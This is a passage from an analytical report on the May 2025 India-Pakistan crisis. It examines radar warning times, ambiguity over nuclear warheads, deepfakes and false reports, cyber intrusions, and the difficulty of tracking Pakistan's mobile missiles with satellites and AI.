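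Reports of the interview with Sanaullah, a politician and former interior minister, give no source for his figure. He also had reasons to make the night sound dangerous. According to The Week, he said in the same interview that Trump's role deserved an independent evaluation, and suggested that Trump might have "saved the world from disaster". Pakistan credits Trump with the ceasefire, but India does not. A narrower escape from nuclear war would give Trump more credit and make India look more reckless. In May, when Pakistan wanted to seem calm, Dar had told Reuters that there was no nuclear concern.

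Even so, the figure is not absurd, because the curve of the Earth hides a low missile from radar until it is close. For a radar 30 metres up and a missile flying at 15 metres, the horizon is about 38.5 kilometres away (4.12 × (√30 + √15)). ThePrint gives the top speed of the BrahMos as about 3,450 kilometres an hour, or roughly 0.95 kilometres a second. At that speed, the missile would arrive about 41 seconds after the radar could first detect it.

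The answer changes greatly with the height of either the radar or the missile.

| Radar | Height of missile | Distance to horizon | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the ground, 30 m up | 10 m | 36 km | 37 seconds |
| On the ground, 30 m up | 15 m | 38.5 km | 41 seconds |
| On the ground, 30 m up | 100 m | 64 km | 67 seconds |
| On an aircraft at 8,000 m | 15 m | 384 km | 6 minutes 45 seconds |
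| On the ground, 30 m up | 15,000 m | 527 km | 9 minutes 15 seconds |

The two longest times are upper limits. A real radar may be too weak to detect a missile that far away, an airborne radar has to pick out a low missile from ground echoes, and the whole flight may be shorter than the time shown.

A radar needs a few seconds to establish a track, and its operators need a few more to report it. If that took ten seconds, the 41 seconds of warning would shrink to about 30. Without that delay, the missile would have to fly about two metres above the ground to leave as little as 30 seconds. Sanaullah's range is therefore a reasonable estimate for a missile that flies very low and very fast towards a single radar close to the target.

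It is less convincing for Pakistan's air defences as a whole. Rawalpindi is about 90 kilometres from the nearest part of the Line of Control, so a BrahMos at full speed would spend at least a minute and a half over territory that Pakistan holds. A radar near the line could have given earlier warning, and one of Pakistan's radar aircraft could have given it much earlier still. But India had been attacking Pakistani radars for two days and may have opened gaps in their coverage.

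The missile may not have flown low for long, either. According to ThePrint, the BrahMos can cruise at up to 15 kilometres and come down to 10 metres near the end of its flight. The one India fired by accident in 2022 flew high, and Pakistan detected it nearly seven minutes before it crashed. India also fired slower missiles on 10 May, including the subsonic SCALP, which would take about two minutes to cover 38.5 kilometres. Pakistan has not published its radar data, so nobody outside its military can check how long it tracked the missiles that hit Nur Khan.

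Whatever the exact time, it was too short for a nuclear reply. In 2013 a former head of Pakistan's missile complex said that a warhead is kept in three or four parts, in three or four places, until the last moment. Nobody could have assembled and launched a warhead in 45 seconds. The missile would have exploded before a warhead could be ready, and people in Rawalpindi would have known it was conventional.

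The doubt could have lasted longer if an explosion had cut the army's communications. More missiles were also on the way that night, which could have prolonged it. A commander who thought one of them might be nuclear could have ordered crews to start assembling warheads. The work would have taken hours, and India or the United States might have detected it in that time.

### Why radar cannot identify a warhead

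Radar waves reflect off a missile's outer skin, so the same missile looks identical on radar whether its warhead is conventional or nuclear. Nuclear warheads give off some radiation, but instruments can detect it only from very close range.

Officers have to judge the warhead from other evidence, such as the type of missile, the unit that fired it, the number of others in the air and whether the enemy has been moving nuclear weapons. Debris suggested that India had already fired some BrahMos missiles with conventional warheads at Pakistan on 7 May, which gave Pakistani officers some reassurance by 10 May. But an officer who believed that India kept a few nuclear-armed BrahMos missiles would still not have been certain that the next one was conventional.

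India says it has no nuclear-armed BrahMos missiles. According to ThePrint, the army, navy and air force operate the BrahMos as a conventional weapon, and it is not in the inventory of the Strategic Forces Command, which manages India's nuclear arsenal. The Indian embassy in Washington also told the Wall Street Journal that India's no-first-use policy should have ruled out any concern. That argument does little to reassure Pakistan, whose officials have never relied on the policy.

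In an essay for CISS, Zahir Kazmi makes the fullest Pakistani case that the BrahMos could carry a nuclear warhead. He argues that the missile can carry 200 to 300 kilograms, enough for a compact Indian nuclear warhead. He also says that India has assigned at least 42 of its Su-30 fighters, which can carry the BrahMos, to the Strategic Forces Command, and that India's defence ministry described the missile as nuclear-capable in a 2024 purchase. South Asian Voices' *Nuclear BrahMos on the Anvil* also argues that India could put a nuclear warhead on the missile if it chose to.

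Independent specialists have not found that India has done so. The Federation of American Scientists notes that a US Air Force intelligence centre listed the BrahMos as conventional in 2017, and says that no public evidence shows it can carry nuclear weapons. SIPRI leaves the missile out of its January 2026 list of India's nuclear forces, which names only the Jaguar and the Mirage 2000 as nuclear aircraft. That counts against Kazmi's argument from the Su-30s. Kristensen and Korda work on nuclear forces for both organisations, so these are not really separate opinions. The American intelligence in the Wall Street Journal's report is evidence against their view.

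The disagreement is partly about what "capable" means. A nuclear warhead might fit on a missile with a large enough payload, but India would also have to design one to suit the missile's shape and withstand the heat and vibration of supersonic flight, and then train crews to handle it. Kazmi shows that this is possible and gives some reasons for suspicion, but does not show that India has done it. On the public evidence, the BrahMos is probably a conventional missile, though Pakistan has reason to worry about it.

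Pakistan's behaviour suggests that its commanders may have thought the same. According to the Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*, Pakistan attacked Indian BrahMos sites as well as air bases on 10 May. If its commanders had believed that some of those missiles were nuclear, they would have thought they were attacking India's nuclear forces. India's policy treats such an attack differently from one on an air base only if the attacker uses nuclear weapons. The commanders may have accepted the risk of attacking nuclear forces, but it seems likelier that they wanted to destroy the conventional missiles that were hitting their bases.

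### Pakistan's missiles and the new rocket force

Indian officers faced a similar doubt about the warheads on missiles coming from Pakistan. SIPRI does not list the Fatah-I and Fatah-II among Pakistan's nuclear forces, but it does list several other short-range missiles, including the Abdali, Ghaznavi and Nasr, and the Babur cruise missile. Kristensen and colleagues think that all of Pakistan's nuclear-capable launchers can also deliver conventional warheads.

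On 3 May, just before the fighting and eleven days after the killings at Pahalgam, Pakistan tested one of these missiles, the Abdali, for the first time since 2013. It gave the range as 450 kilometres, up from the 180 it had previously stated. Pakistan's military had said in 2013 that the Abdali could carry both nuclear and conventional warheads, and in the official statement on the new test, Pakistan praised the readiness of its "Strategic Forces". On 10 May, an Indian radar operator who saw a ballistic missile coming from Pakistan might not have been able to tell whether it was a Fatah-II or an Abdali.

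Kazmi writes that Pakistan has clearly stated which of its missiles are nuclear. This is true of the Abdali, but Pakistan says the missile has both conventional and nuclear roles, so an officer tracking one cannot tell from that which warhead it carries. Kazmi's warning about the BrahMos applies at least as well to the Abdali, because Pakistan has openly declared its nuclear role.

In August 2025 Pakistan announced an Army Rocket Force Command for its conventional missiles. The two countries give different reasons. Kazmi presents it as a responsible step that separates conventional missiles from the nuclear command. General Chauhan said in The Week's *A year after Operation Sindoor* (2026) that Pakistan had "recognised that ambiguity as a mistake". He meant that Pakistan could not use much of its missile force in May without raising the possibility of nuclear war. Both explanations may be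 right, since a separate force would make misunderstandings less likely and conventional missiles easier to use.

The Indian analyst Shalini Chawla writes in *The Rationale for Pakistan's Army Rocket Force Command* (2025) that the force answers directly to army headquarters, and she infers that the SPD has no part in controlling the conventional missiles. This would reduce the risk of a mix-up inside Pakistan, such as a unit receiving the wrong orders or the wrong warhead.

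It would help India much less during an attack, because radar does not show which command a missile belongs to. It could help only if the new force used only missiles that never carry nuclear warheads, based them away from nuclear missiles and made them look different in flight. As far as outsiders know, the Fatah missiles meet the first condition. But the new force may also use the Fatah-4, a cruise missile unveiled by Pakistan that August, which could look much like the nuclear-capable Babur on radar.

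### How close was nuclear war?

Those who think nuclear war was close can point to the strike near the SPD, the announced NCA meeting and the alarm in Washington. Christopher Clary, who wrote the Stimson Center's account, told Reuters that the attack on Nur Khan may have seemed more dangerous to Pakistan than India intended. He compared the crisis to Russian roulette, in which surviving one pull of the trigger is no reason to pull it again.

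Yet both governments held back in ways the other could see. Neither sent piloted aircraft across the border, even on the last night, and India did not mass troops for an invasion, which might have crossed one of Pakistan's nuclear thresholds. Pakistan's nuclear signals were also weaker than in 2019. After the NCA met that year, Pakistan's military spokesman told India, "I hope you know what the [National Command Authority] means". In 2025 the defence minister went on television to play the subject down.

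No public evidence shows that either government ordered its forces to prepare nuclear weapons. Such an order would be secret, so the lack of evidence does not prove that none was given. The Stimson Center points out that if American intelligence did detect a change in Pakistan's arsenal on 8 or 9 May, the change happened without an announced NCA meeting, so Asif's denial would not rule out an order either. But American, Indian and Pakistani officials have all described the crisis to journalists, often anonymously, and none of the main accounts includes a report that warheads moved.

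The two countries therefore seem to have been several decisions away from nuclear war. Pakistan would have had to conclude that its arsenal or its survival was in danger, order crews to assemble warheads and move them to launchers, and then decide to fire. Most of McClafferty's evidence suggests that leaders thought they could control the fighting, though her Indian and Pakistani interviewees disagreed about how weak the incentives to use nuclear weapons first were. One former Indian officer was confident that the strike on Nur Khan would not lead to nuclear war because such a war would be equally bad for both sides.

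That confidence assumes that Pakistan's leaders knew the strike was limited. An Indian missile that strayed a mile from Nur Khan could have hit the SPD. Pakistani officers would then have had to decide whether India was trying to destroy their nuclear command, with more missiles in the air and an Indian general not answering the phone. If Chauhan is right, India did hit the Kirana Hills by mistake at some point in the fighting.

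## False reports, synthetic media and cyber intrusions

In May 2025, false signals came from the media as well as from radar. Television channels, websites and social media accounts in both countries reported victories, surrenders and disasters that had not happened. Some of them used synthetic media, which means images, audio or video made or altered with AI. There is enough dated evidence to trace three of the false reports from their first appearance to their correction.

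### The spokesman's admission

On 8 May a deepfake video spread on X (formerly Twitter). It had been altered with AI so that Pakistan's military spokesman, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, seemed to confirm the loss of two JF-17 fighters.

Several Indian news organisations treated the video as a genuine admission. According to Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, News18 Bangla broadcast part of it, and the Times of India, The Statesman and the Free Press Journal published articles about it. All four later removed or rewrote their reports. Sagar and Mahajan (2025), in *The Digital Frontier*, say that X users shared the video nearly 700,000 times before the investigative group Bellingcat exposed it, though that figure may be the number of views.

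The correction took about a day. At 1:15 p.m. on 9 May, Chatterjee published the findings of BOOM, another Indian fact-checking organisation, in *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake*. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, had told BOOM that the voice in the video was AI-generated and that the lips did not match it.

Two Pakistani fact-checkers, Soch Fact Check (2025) and The Express Tribune, also called the video a fake. The Express Tribune's *FACT CHECK* traced the pictures to a press conference Chaudhry gave on 8 May, while BOOM and Alt News traced them to one on 27 December 2024. The December date is more convincing, because Alt News matched the journalists in the audience, their clothes and their seating order.

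Nighat Dad, founder of a Pakistani digital-rights group, thought the lip movements in the video were nearly perfect. RNZ (2025) quotes her as saying that only the dialect of Urdu and some mispronounced words showed it was fake. Someone who did not speak Urdu well would have missed both.

The video could have misled Indians about how the air battle was going, one day after India had lost several aircraft of its own. Pakistan's commanders knew how many aircraft they had, so it could not have deceived them.

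### The rumour of a radiation leak

The rumour about the Kirana Hills was harder to correct because part of it may have been true. On 11 May, the day after the ceasefire, Air Marshal A. K. Bharti listed Sargodha among the places India had struck. People online then asked whether India had also hit the nuclear storage site that many believe is in the hills nearby. On 12 May, Bharti told a journalist that it had not, The Wire reported. But he also jokingly thanked the journalist for telling India that the hills housed a nuclear installation, and some listeners may have taken this as a hint.

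Around midnight that night, several popular Indian accounts on X published almost identical posts claiming that leaking radiation had caused a medical emergency in Pakistan. *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (Khan, Raj and Khan, 2025), a study for an American think tank, found that the hospital photographs in these posts dated from the Covid-19 pandemic.

A memorandum supposedly from a Pakistani ministry followed on 13 May. Alt News pointed out that it misspelled "Confidential", gave the time of the leak as "24-55 hours" and named indium-192 as the source. A scientist told the site that no sealed indium-192 source exists, so the forger probably meant iridium-192, which hospitals use. The Indian website OpIndia published an article about the memorandum anyway, but warned that it might be fake.

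On 15 May, almost three days after the midnight posts, a spokesperson for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, said that, based on the information available to the agency, there had been no leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan, according to The Week's *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan IAEA* (2025). The IAEA told BBC Urdu the same, according to The Express Tribune's *IAEA refutes Indian media reports of radiation leak in Pakistan* (2025). The agency does not inspect Pakistan's weapons sites, so it had no direct knowledge of the hills, but no evidence of a leak has appeared since.

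There is some evidence that a weapon hit the hills. In July 2025 Business Today (2025) reported that a satellite-imagery analyst had found signs of an impact on one side of a hill but no damage to the more distant tunnels. The analyst thought India had meant the strike as a warning. General Chauhan called it an accident. According to The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026), he reasoned that the drones looking for radars around Sargodha could fly for about two hours and that one "must have come and hit one of those hills". He did not say that anyone had tracked the munition to the hills, so he seems to have inferred this from how the weapon works and from pictures of smoke.

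Pakistan's foreign ministry rejected Chauhan's account and added that nothing strategic or sensitive had been compromised, according to The Week's *Did Indian loitering munition hit Kirana Hills?* (2026). The second claim could be true even if Chauhan is right, because a drone that hits an empty hillside damages nothing important. Bharti's denial was probably sincere, but it was wrong if Chauhan is right. People who had seen the smoke had a reason to doubt the denial, and forgers could exploit that doubt.

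The rumour came too late to affect the fighting. If it had spread on the morning of 10 May, Pakistan's officers could have checked their own site, but Indian and American officials could not, and they might have wondered whether Pakistan believed its nuclear weapons were under attack.

### The power-grid claim

At 5:54 a.m. on 10 May, less than four hours after the first explosion at Nur Khan, Aaj News' *Pakistani cyberattack cripples 70% of India's power grid* (2025) reported widespread blackouts in major Indian cities. Aaj, a Pakistani broadcaster, cited only "initial reports", so it may not have been the first to make the claim. Other Pakistani outlets also carried it, including Profit, whose *Several sensitive Indian online domains targeted in cyberattack, including BJP websites* warned that nobody had independently verified it.

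The Indian government's Press Information Bureau (PIB) rejected the claim on X at about 6:55 a.m. Pakistan time, an hour after Aaj's report. PIB's *List of Fact Checks since beginning of Operation Sindoor* (Sindoor was India's name for its campaign) links to the post but doesn't give the time, which is calculated here from the post's ID number.

The claim may have grown out of a real attempt to overload a website with traffic, which would not cut off electricity. CAPS (2025), a paper from an Indian air-power institute, lists the website of India's national transmission company among those that Pakistan-based hackers targeted in this way.

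Of the three false reports, officials corrected this one fastest, probably because it was the easiest to check. Hundreds of millions of Indians would have noticed a blackout on that scale. Exposing the deepfake required forensic work, and answering the Kirana rumour required a statement from an organisation that both countries might believe. Even an hour's delay in correcting a false report is much longer than a missile's flight between India and Pakistan, though it is probably shorter than the time Pakistan would need to assemble its warheads and move them to launchers.

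A correction also reaches only some of the people who saw the original claim. Khan and colleagues examined 437 misleading posts on X and found Community Notes, which are corrections written by users, on only 73 of them. An AI-generated picture of Rawalpindi's cricket stadium in ruins had 9.6 million views and no note. ISD, a research group that studies online extremism, found that a note on a misleading photograph of a crashed Indian jet later disappeared.

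### Invented victories on television

Some of the most extreme invented stories came from established Indian news channels. According to Khan and colleagues, Zee News, News18 India and others reported that Pakistan's army chief had been arrested in a coup and that Indian forces had taken Islamabad. ABP News and several other outlets used a photograph of a 2023 naval exercise to report an attack on Karachi's port, and an Indian cabinet minister, Kiren Rijiju, shared the story. Aaj Tak showed Israeli air strikes on Gaza as Indian strikes on Pakistan. BOOM's *Operation Sindoor* describes a surge of live misreporting late on 8 May, when real attacks were under way and viewers most needed accurate news.

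Khan and colleagues also found that Pakistani outlets, including Samaa TV, GNN and Dunya News, published unverified stories with misleading pictures. Pakistani accounts on X spread claims that Indian troops had raised a white flag and that Pakistan had captured an Indian pilot, Squadron Leader Shivangi Singh. The study gives more examples from India, but its sampling does not show which country's media published more false reports.

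Some people knowingly spread false reports. The Jaipur Dialogues, an Indian account with more than 460,000 followers, wrote, "If the news damages Pakistan — true or false — amplify it." Pakistan's government lifted its long ban on X as the fighting began, a move Samaa TV described as a way to counter India's narrative.

The false broadcasts were a problem for India's own government. *Operation Sindoor and India-Pakistan’s Escalated Rivalry in Cyberspace*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, says that Indian officials tried to control false stories but were often caught unprepared, and that the channels weakened India's case abroad. After the fighting, General Chauhan said that his forces had spent 15 per cent of their time countering false news, according to a Times of India report cited in Wan's SIPRI paper, *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2026). The figure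 is presumably an estimate, but it suggests that false reports took up considerable time for people who also had to check real ones.

Official corrections can mislead too. In its list, PIB dismisses as false a China Daily report that at least three Indian jets had crashed in Kashmir. The Washington Post found three crash sites, two of them in Kashmir. China Daily may have had the details wrong, but readers who trusted it would have understood the air battle better than those who trusted PIB.

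### How much of it was made with AI?

Most false content did not involve AI. BOOM published 101 fact-checks in May 2025, 69 of them about the conflict. Of the 101, 65 concerned old or unrelated material and 13 involved AI. PIB's list, which covers only Indian government corrections, shows a similar pattern. Of its 43 entries, at least 13 describe old images or videos, a few concern forged documents, and none mentions AI. Neither list is a random sample, because fact-checkers choose what to investigate.

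Old footage is easy to find and looks real because it shows real events, though not the ones described in the captions. Other clips came from video games. One from a flight simulator, which supposedly showed Pakistani jets being shot down over India, had 2.2 million views. Reports of a coup in Pakistan, the capture of Islamabad and a blackout in India were invented and did not depend on images.

AI is most useful to a forger who wants to show a particular person saying a particular thing, such as Chaudhry admitting the loss of two jets, because there is no old footage to reuse. Forgers have continued to use AI this way since the ceasefire. *How AI-Driven Deepfakes Are Fueling Disinformation Against India On X* (Rebelo, Alphonso and Chowdhury, 2025) describes a coordinated campaign of deepfakes of Indian military and national leaders. News On AIR's *Fact Check* (2026) reports that in May 2026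 a deepfake showed India's defence secretary saying that Pakistan had jammed Indian systems on 10 May 2025. Whether Pakistan's jamming worked is still in dispute, so a fake like this could also distort what each side learns from the last crisis.

### Did false reports influence any leader?

Wan argues that AI-enabled disinformation after India's first strikes "could easily have spiralled into an extended conflict", possibly with a direct nuclear confrontation. He points to artificially generated stories of captured territory and destroyed targets that reached mainstream channels in both countries. He warns that such stories might hide more of what is happening on the battlefield in a later crisis, causing governments to misjudge their position.

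SIPRI's Matt Korda similarly warned in June 2025 that third-party disinformation, combined with strikes on nuclear-related sites, had risked turning a conventional conflict into a nuclear crisis. ThePrint's headline, *Strikes on nuclear infra, disinfo nearly sparked nuclear crisis* (2025), makes a nuclear crisis sound closer than Korda did.

Wan's use of "easily" is hard to defend because he does not identify a military decision that a false report changed, and no public evidence shows that any leader ordered, delayed or cancelled an attack because of one. The Stimson Center called the disinformation exceptional but also found that both governments tried to calibrate their escalation. Wan's warning about future crises is more persuasive than his account of this one, and it applies equally to disinformation made with or without AI.

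Politicians in both countries repeated false content. Rijiju shared the Indian channels' false story of an attack on Karachi. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, addressed the Senate after the ceasefire and quoted praise for the air force from an AI-generated image of a Daily Telegraph front page. Neither man is known to have made a military decision because of what he had seen. Pakistan reportedly feared an attack on Karachi two days after the channels invented theirs, but the Indian warships at sea were a much better reason for concern.

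Commanders are hard to deceive in this way because they have radars, reports from their own units and intelligence staff, but they are more vulnerable when those sources fail. Chauhan says that Pakistan was still trying on 12 May to obtain images of the places it had attacked. He has an interest in saying that Pakistan could not prove any success, but if he is right, its officers had reason to look for clues in videos posted by the public. A fake video could have persuaded them that a failed strike had worked, or that a successful one had failed.

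Chauhan also said India had decided it would always deliver the last strike. A government with such a rule would be especially vulnerable to a false report of an attack just after a ceasefire, because it would want to respond.

False reports can inflame the public more easily than they can deceive the military, because viewers have no radar data to check them against. People who believe that their army has captured the enemy's capital will not understand why the government wants to stop, and people who believe that the enemy is holding one of their pilots may demand revenge. Leaders may know that a story is false but find it politically risky to say so. In May 2025 this pressure did not prevent a ceasefire. False reports of victory may even have helped, because each government could tell people who thought they were winning that they had won. But such reports could make the next crisis more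 dangerous if the public, or politicians who believed them, expect another easy win.

### Spying or preparing to attack?

A cyber intrusion can also be a false signal if the victim misjudges its purpose. In September 2019 India's computer emergency response team warned the state company that runs the country's nuclear power stations about malware on its network. The infected computer was on the administrative network of the Kudankulam plant in southern India. When the story became public in late October, a plant official said a cyberattack on the plant's control systems was not possible. The next day the company admitted it had found malware, but said the infected computer was isolated from the systems that run the plant. The official's statement was consistent with the company's, but it had left the impression that nothing had happened.

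Security researchers identified the malware as DTrack, a spying tool they associate with North Korean hackers. Nothing connects it with Pakistan or with India's nuclear weapons. But if Indian officials had found it that February, while Pakistan was holding an Indian pilot, they would probably have suspected Pakistan first.

The victim of a cyber intrusion cannot easily tell spying from preparation for sabotage, because both involve getting into a network and staying there unnoticed, and a map of the network is useful for both. Even if investigators find that an intruder has only copied files, they may not know what the intruder planned to do next, and destructive code could be added later. The victim therefore has to judge the intruder's purpose partly from what it already believes about the country it suspects.

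Wan points out that countries have little shared experience in judging what counts as a serious cyberattack, and that ministries within one government may disagree. Small intrusions that seem harmless separately could also look like a campaign when officials consider them together.

Many cyberattacks were reported in May 2025. CAPS cites the cyber police of Maharashtra, an Indian state, who attributed more than 1.5 million attacks on Indian infrastructure after the Pahalgam killings to seven hacking groups. Only 150 succeeded, or about one in 10,000. Rizwan (2025), in *Indo-Pak Conflict*, reports that the security company CloudSEK found many claims by hacker groups linked to Pakistan to be exaggerated or false. A government that judged the damage by either the police's total or the hackers' claims would have greatly overestimated it.

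*Cyber Warfare During Operation Sindoor* (2025) shows how quickly investigators can read intent into an intrusion. It found that malware used against India was compiled a few days before the Pahalgam killings. It infers from this date that the hackers knew about the killings in advance, and treats the date as support for India's claim that the killings were planned from Pakistan.

The malware's date is weak evidence that the hackers knew about the Pahalgam attack in advance. Hackers can falsify dates, and groups that constantly spy on India regularly produce new malware. If such a group finishes a new program every week or two, it will usually have finished one shortly before any attack, whether or not it knew the attack was coming. The evidence would be stronger if the program had contained material about Pahalgam that only someone with advance knowledge could have prepared.

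### When officers distrust their own screens

No public evidence shows that hackers have entered either country's missile-warning or nuclear command networks. If officers found an intruder in one of these networks, they would have to consider whether the intruder could change what their screens showed. Wan notes that cyber operations have triggered false missile alarms during the war in Ukraine.

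The made-up radar from the earlier example, with its alarm rates of 99 per cent for attacks and 0.1 per cent for harmless tracks, can show how much a small suspicion matters in a crisis, when one ambiguous track in 1,000 is an attack. Suppose that officers now believe there is a chance c that an intruder controls the display, and that a display under his control would show an alarm half the time, whatever was happening. The chance of an alarm is then

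0.99(1 − c) + 0.5c

if the track is an attack, and

0.001(1 − c) + 0.5c

if it is harmless. As c grows, the two become more alike, so the alarm says less about whether there is an attack.

| Suspected chance that an intruder controls the display | Chance that an alarm is right | Chance of an attack when there is no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 14% | 1 in 67,000 |
| 10% | 2% | 1 in 16,000 |

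Even a 1 per cent suspicion of an intrusion reduces the chance that an alarm is true from 50 to 14 per cent. That suspicion would protect officers against a false alarm planted by an intruder, but it would also lead them to discount a true one.

Officers who suspect an intruder in their radar network also have less reason to trust a screen that shows no attack. If they put the chance of an intrusion at 10 per cent, an attack that the radar has not shown is six times as likely as before, though still very unlikely. This could matter if one government phoned the other to say that it had launched nothing and that the other side's radars would confirm it. Officers who distrusted their radars would have to decide whether to believe the caller. Disconnecting the network to remove any intruder would lose them warning time. They would need evidence that an intruder could not have altered, such as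 a radar on a separate network or a call to the base that was supposedly under attack.

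## Tracking mobile missiles and submarines, and the fear of a disarming strike

Accurate surveillance can also cause a misperception. Pakistan carries its land-based missiles on trucks and protects them by moving and hiding them, which works only while India cannot find them. If Pakistani commanders believed that India could find them, they would want to send the launchers out of their garrisons early in a crisis. Indian satellites would then correctly show empty garages and convoys on the roads, but analysts could not tell from the images whether the launchers were going into hiding or preparing to fire.

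Pakistan fears a disarming strike, an attack meant to destroy a country's nuclear weapons before it can use them. Strategists also call this counterforce. The fear can reinforce itself, because an Indian officer who thinks Pakistan is about to fire has a reason to strike first.

Dispersal is especially hard to interpret in Pakistan because its nuclear-capable launchers can also fire conventional missiles. The Federation of American Scientists points out that even at a base with a nuclear role, most launchers might have conventional roles. In a missile war like that of May 2025, crews would leave their garrisons to survive. Their trucks might not be carrying nuclear warheads, which Pakistan stores separately. A convoy leaving a warhead storage site would be more alarming, and Pakistan would try hard to hide it.

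### What each side can see

In 2003 India's best satellite could make out objects about 6 metres across, enough to find an aircraft hangar but not to identify a truck. By 2018 its best satellite could make out objects 65 centimetres across. Christopher Clary and Vipin Narang, who describe this change in *India's Counterforce Temptations* (2019), say that such pictures can show whether a truck has a spare tyre. India also had two radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud, and it could buy daily pictures from a company with about 150 small satellites. Those pictures were coarser, but good enough to show whether support vehicles had left a missile base. In October 2024 India approved a plan for 52 more surveillance satellites.

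Unlike satellites, drones can watch a place continuously. India's Israeli-made Herons can fly up to 1,000 kilometres from base, and this type of drone can carry a radar that detects moving vehicles. A drone circling near a storage site could follow each large truck that left, but it would have to survive Pakistan's fighters and Chinese-made air-defence missiles. India's attacks on Pakistani air defences in May 2025 made the sky safer for such drones, which gave Pakistani commanders another reason to worry about the radars they had lost.

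Pakistan has fewer satellites than India and depends heavily on China, which built and launched Pakistan's first modern imaging satellite in 2018. Indian officers say China also helped Pakistan during the fighting in May 2025. Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who ran the Indian Army's information systems at the time, spoke of "both overt and covert support", according to ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India’s first AI-enabled operation*. The army's deputy chief, Rahul Singh, had said in July 2025 that China gave Pakistan live information about Indian positions. Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, called suggestions of outside support factually incorrect. India has published no evidence that would settle the matter. If Singh is right, Pakistan can see more than its own satellites would allow, and India has to consider what China might pass on in a nuclear crisis.

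Even outsiders can find many of the garrisons. Kristensen and colleagues use commercial imagery to identify what appear to be new launchers and facilities at Pakistani army bases, though they warn that there is little authoritative information about which bases have nuclear roles. A missile in its garage is therefore fairly easy to locate, which is why Pakistan would want to move it.

### The Indian Army's claims about AI

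Software can search images and radio signals much faster than people. In October 2025 Sahni told reporters that the army had used 23 applications in the May fighting to build a picture of the battlefield and assess the results of strikes. One collected and analysed electronic signals. Others forecast the weather for long-range artillery and, according to Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025), mapped where threats were concentrated. Sahni said humans remained in control of decisions and a language model built for the military would be ready in about six months.

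His most striking claim was an accuracy of 94 per cent. The Tribune's *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets* explains this most fully. The army fed 26 years of data into a model, including where each piece of Pakistani equipment had been and which unit had used it. The model could combine this with live information to indicate where a particular gun or missile unit would be on the border.

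Nobody outside India's armed forces has verified the 94 per cent figure, and the published reports do not define it. It could mean that 94 per cent of the predicted positions were right or that the model found 94 per cent of the weapons, and the reports don't specify how close a prediction had to be to count as right. Sahni was more cautious when a reporter asked whether AI had located enemy infantry, crediting "reasonably assured models", satellite tracking and live feeds, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Steered Planning and Targeting in Operation Sindoor, Army Says*.

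The definition matters greatly for finding nuclear missiles. Suppose an area contains 10 launchers and 1,000 other large trucks, and software classifies 94 per cent of each correctly. It will flag 9 or 10 launchers, but also 60 of the other trucks, so only about one flagged vehicle in seven will be a launcher.

A model that learns from past movements also works best when the enemy repeats them. Guns near the border may return to the same positions for years, but nuclear missile crews hiding from an attack would have good reason to go somewhere they had never been. The Tribune also reports that the army modified the signals application in record time during the operation, which left little time for testing.

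Pakistan publishes less about its military use of AI than India does. Hussain and Khan, two Pakistani academics writing in The News International, say that Pakistan's air force has set up a Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Computing and, in 2020, introduced a course on using AI in electronic warfare. In 2022 the army set up a Centre of Emerging Technologies, which does AI research for cybersecurity. Hussain and Khan consider Pakistan's military use of AI limited compared with India's. There appears to be no public evidence that either centre has produced a tool for tracking Indian missiles.

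Indian claims can affect Pakistani behaviour whether or not they are true. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Topychkanov 2020), Indian and Pakistani contributors already thought that AI could make a country doubt whether its nuclear forces would survive an attack, and that India and Pakistan were both well behind in military AI. Sahni presumably wanted to advertise the army's success, but a Pakistani planner cannot check his figure and may feel safer assuming that India can find the launchers.

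### Where a launcher could be after an hour

If India photographs a launcher on the road, the picture immediately starts to go out of date. A launcher that travels at speed v for time t could be anywhere in a circle of area

A = π(vt)²

The area that must be searched grows with the square of the delay. A launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 35 square kilometres after five minutes, and within about 5,000 after an hour.

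Two other delays in the table each include the eight minutes a ballistic missile takes to arrive, about the flight time between Agra and Lahore. One also includes 30 minutes for analysts to find the launcher in the picture, and the other includes one minute for software to find it. In the last column, a nuclear warhead is assumed to destroy any launcher within 2 kilometres, a round number chosen for the example.

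| Delay | Distance the launcher could travel | Area to search | Warheads needed to cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3.3 km | 35 sq km | 3 |
| 9 minutes (software, then missile flight) | 6 km | 113 sq km | 9 |
| 38 minutes (analysts, then missile flight) | 25 km | 2,000 sq km | 160 |
| 1 hour | 40 km | 5,000 sq km | 400 |

The software reduces the area by a factor of about 18, which explains why armed forces want it and their opponents fear it. But it cannot shorten the missile's flight. Even if the software worked instantly, the launcher could move more than 5 kilometres in the eight minutes before the missile arrived. To do better, India would need a drone or satellite that kept watching the launcher and a weapon that could change course on the way.

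These areas are upper limits, because a heavy launcher mostly keeps to roads and may stop under a bridge that Indian analysts already know about. But the calculation assumes that India has correctly sighted the launcher, which it might not have done. Optical satellites cannot see through cloud, and radar satellites can observe a place only while passing over it.

### Finding all of them at once

A disarming strike would have to destroy nearly every missile that could reach a large Indian city at nearly the same time, because surviving crews would know that a nuclear war had begun. Clary and Narang estimate that there are perhaps several dozen such missiles. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Pakistans Nuclear Inventory Fact Sheet June 2025* (2025) gives a total of about 106 land-based missiles, including short-range ones.

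If India had a chance q of finding and destroying each of n launchers, independently of the others, its chance of destroying all of them would be qⁿ. The results for 50 launchers are as follows.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95% |

India could therefore be very good at tracking launchers and still expect to lose several cities. In practice the launchers' chances of survival would not be independent, because one tunnel that India did not know about could hide many launchers, and one bomb on a garage could destroy several.

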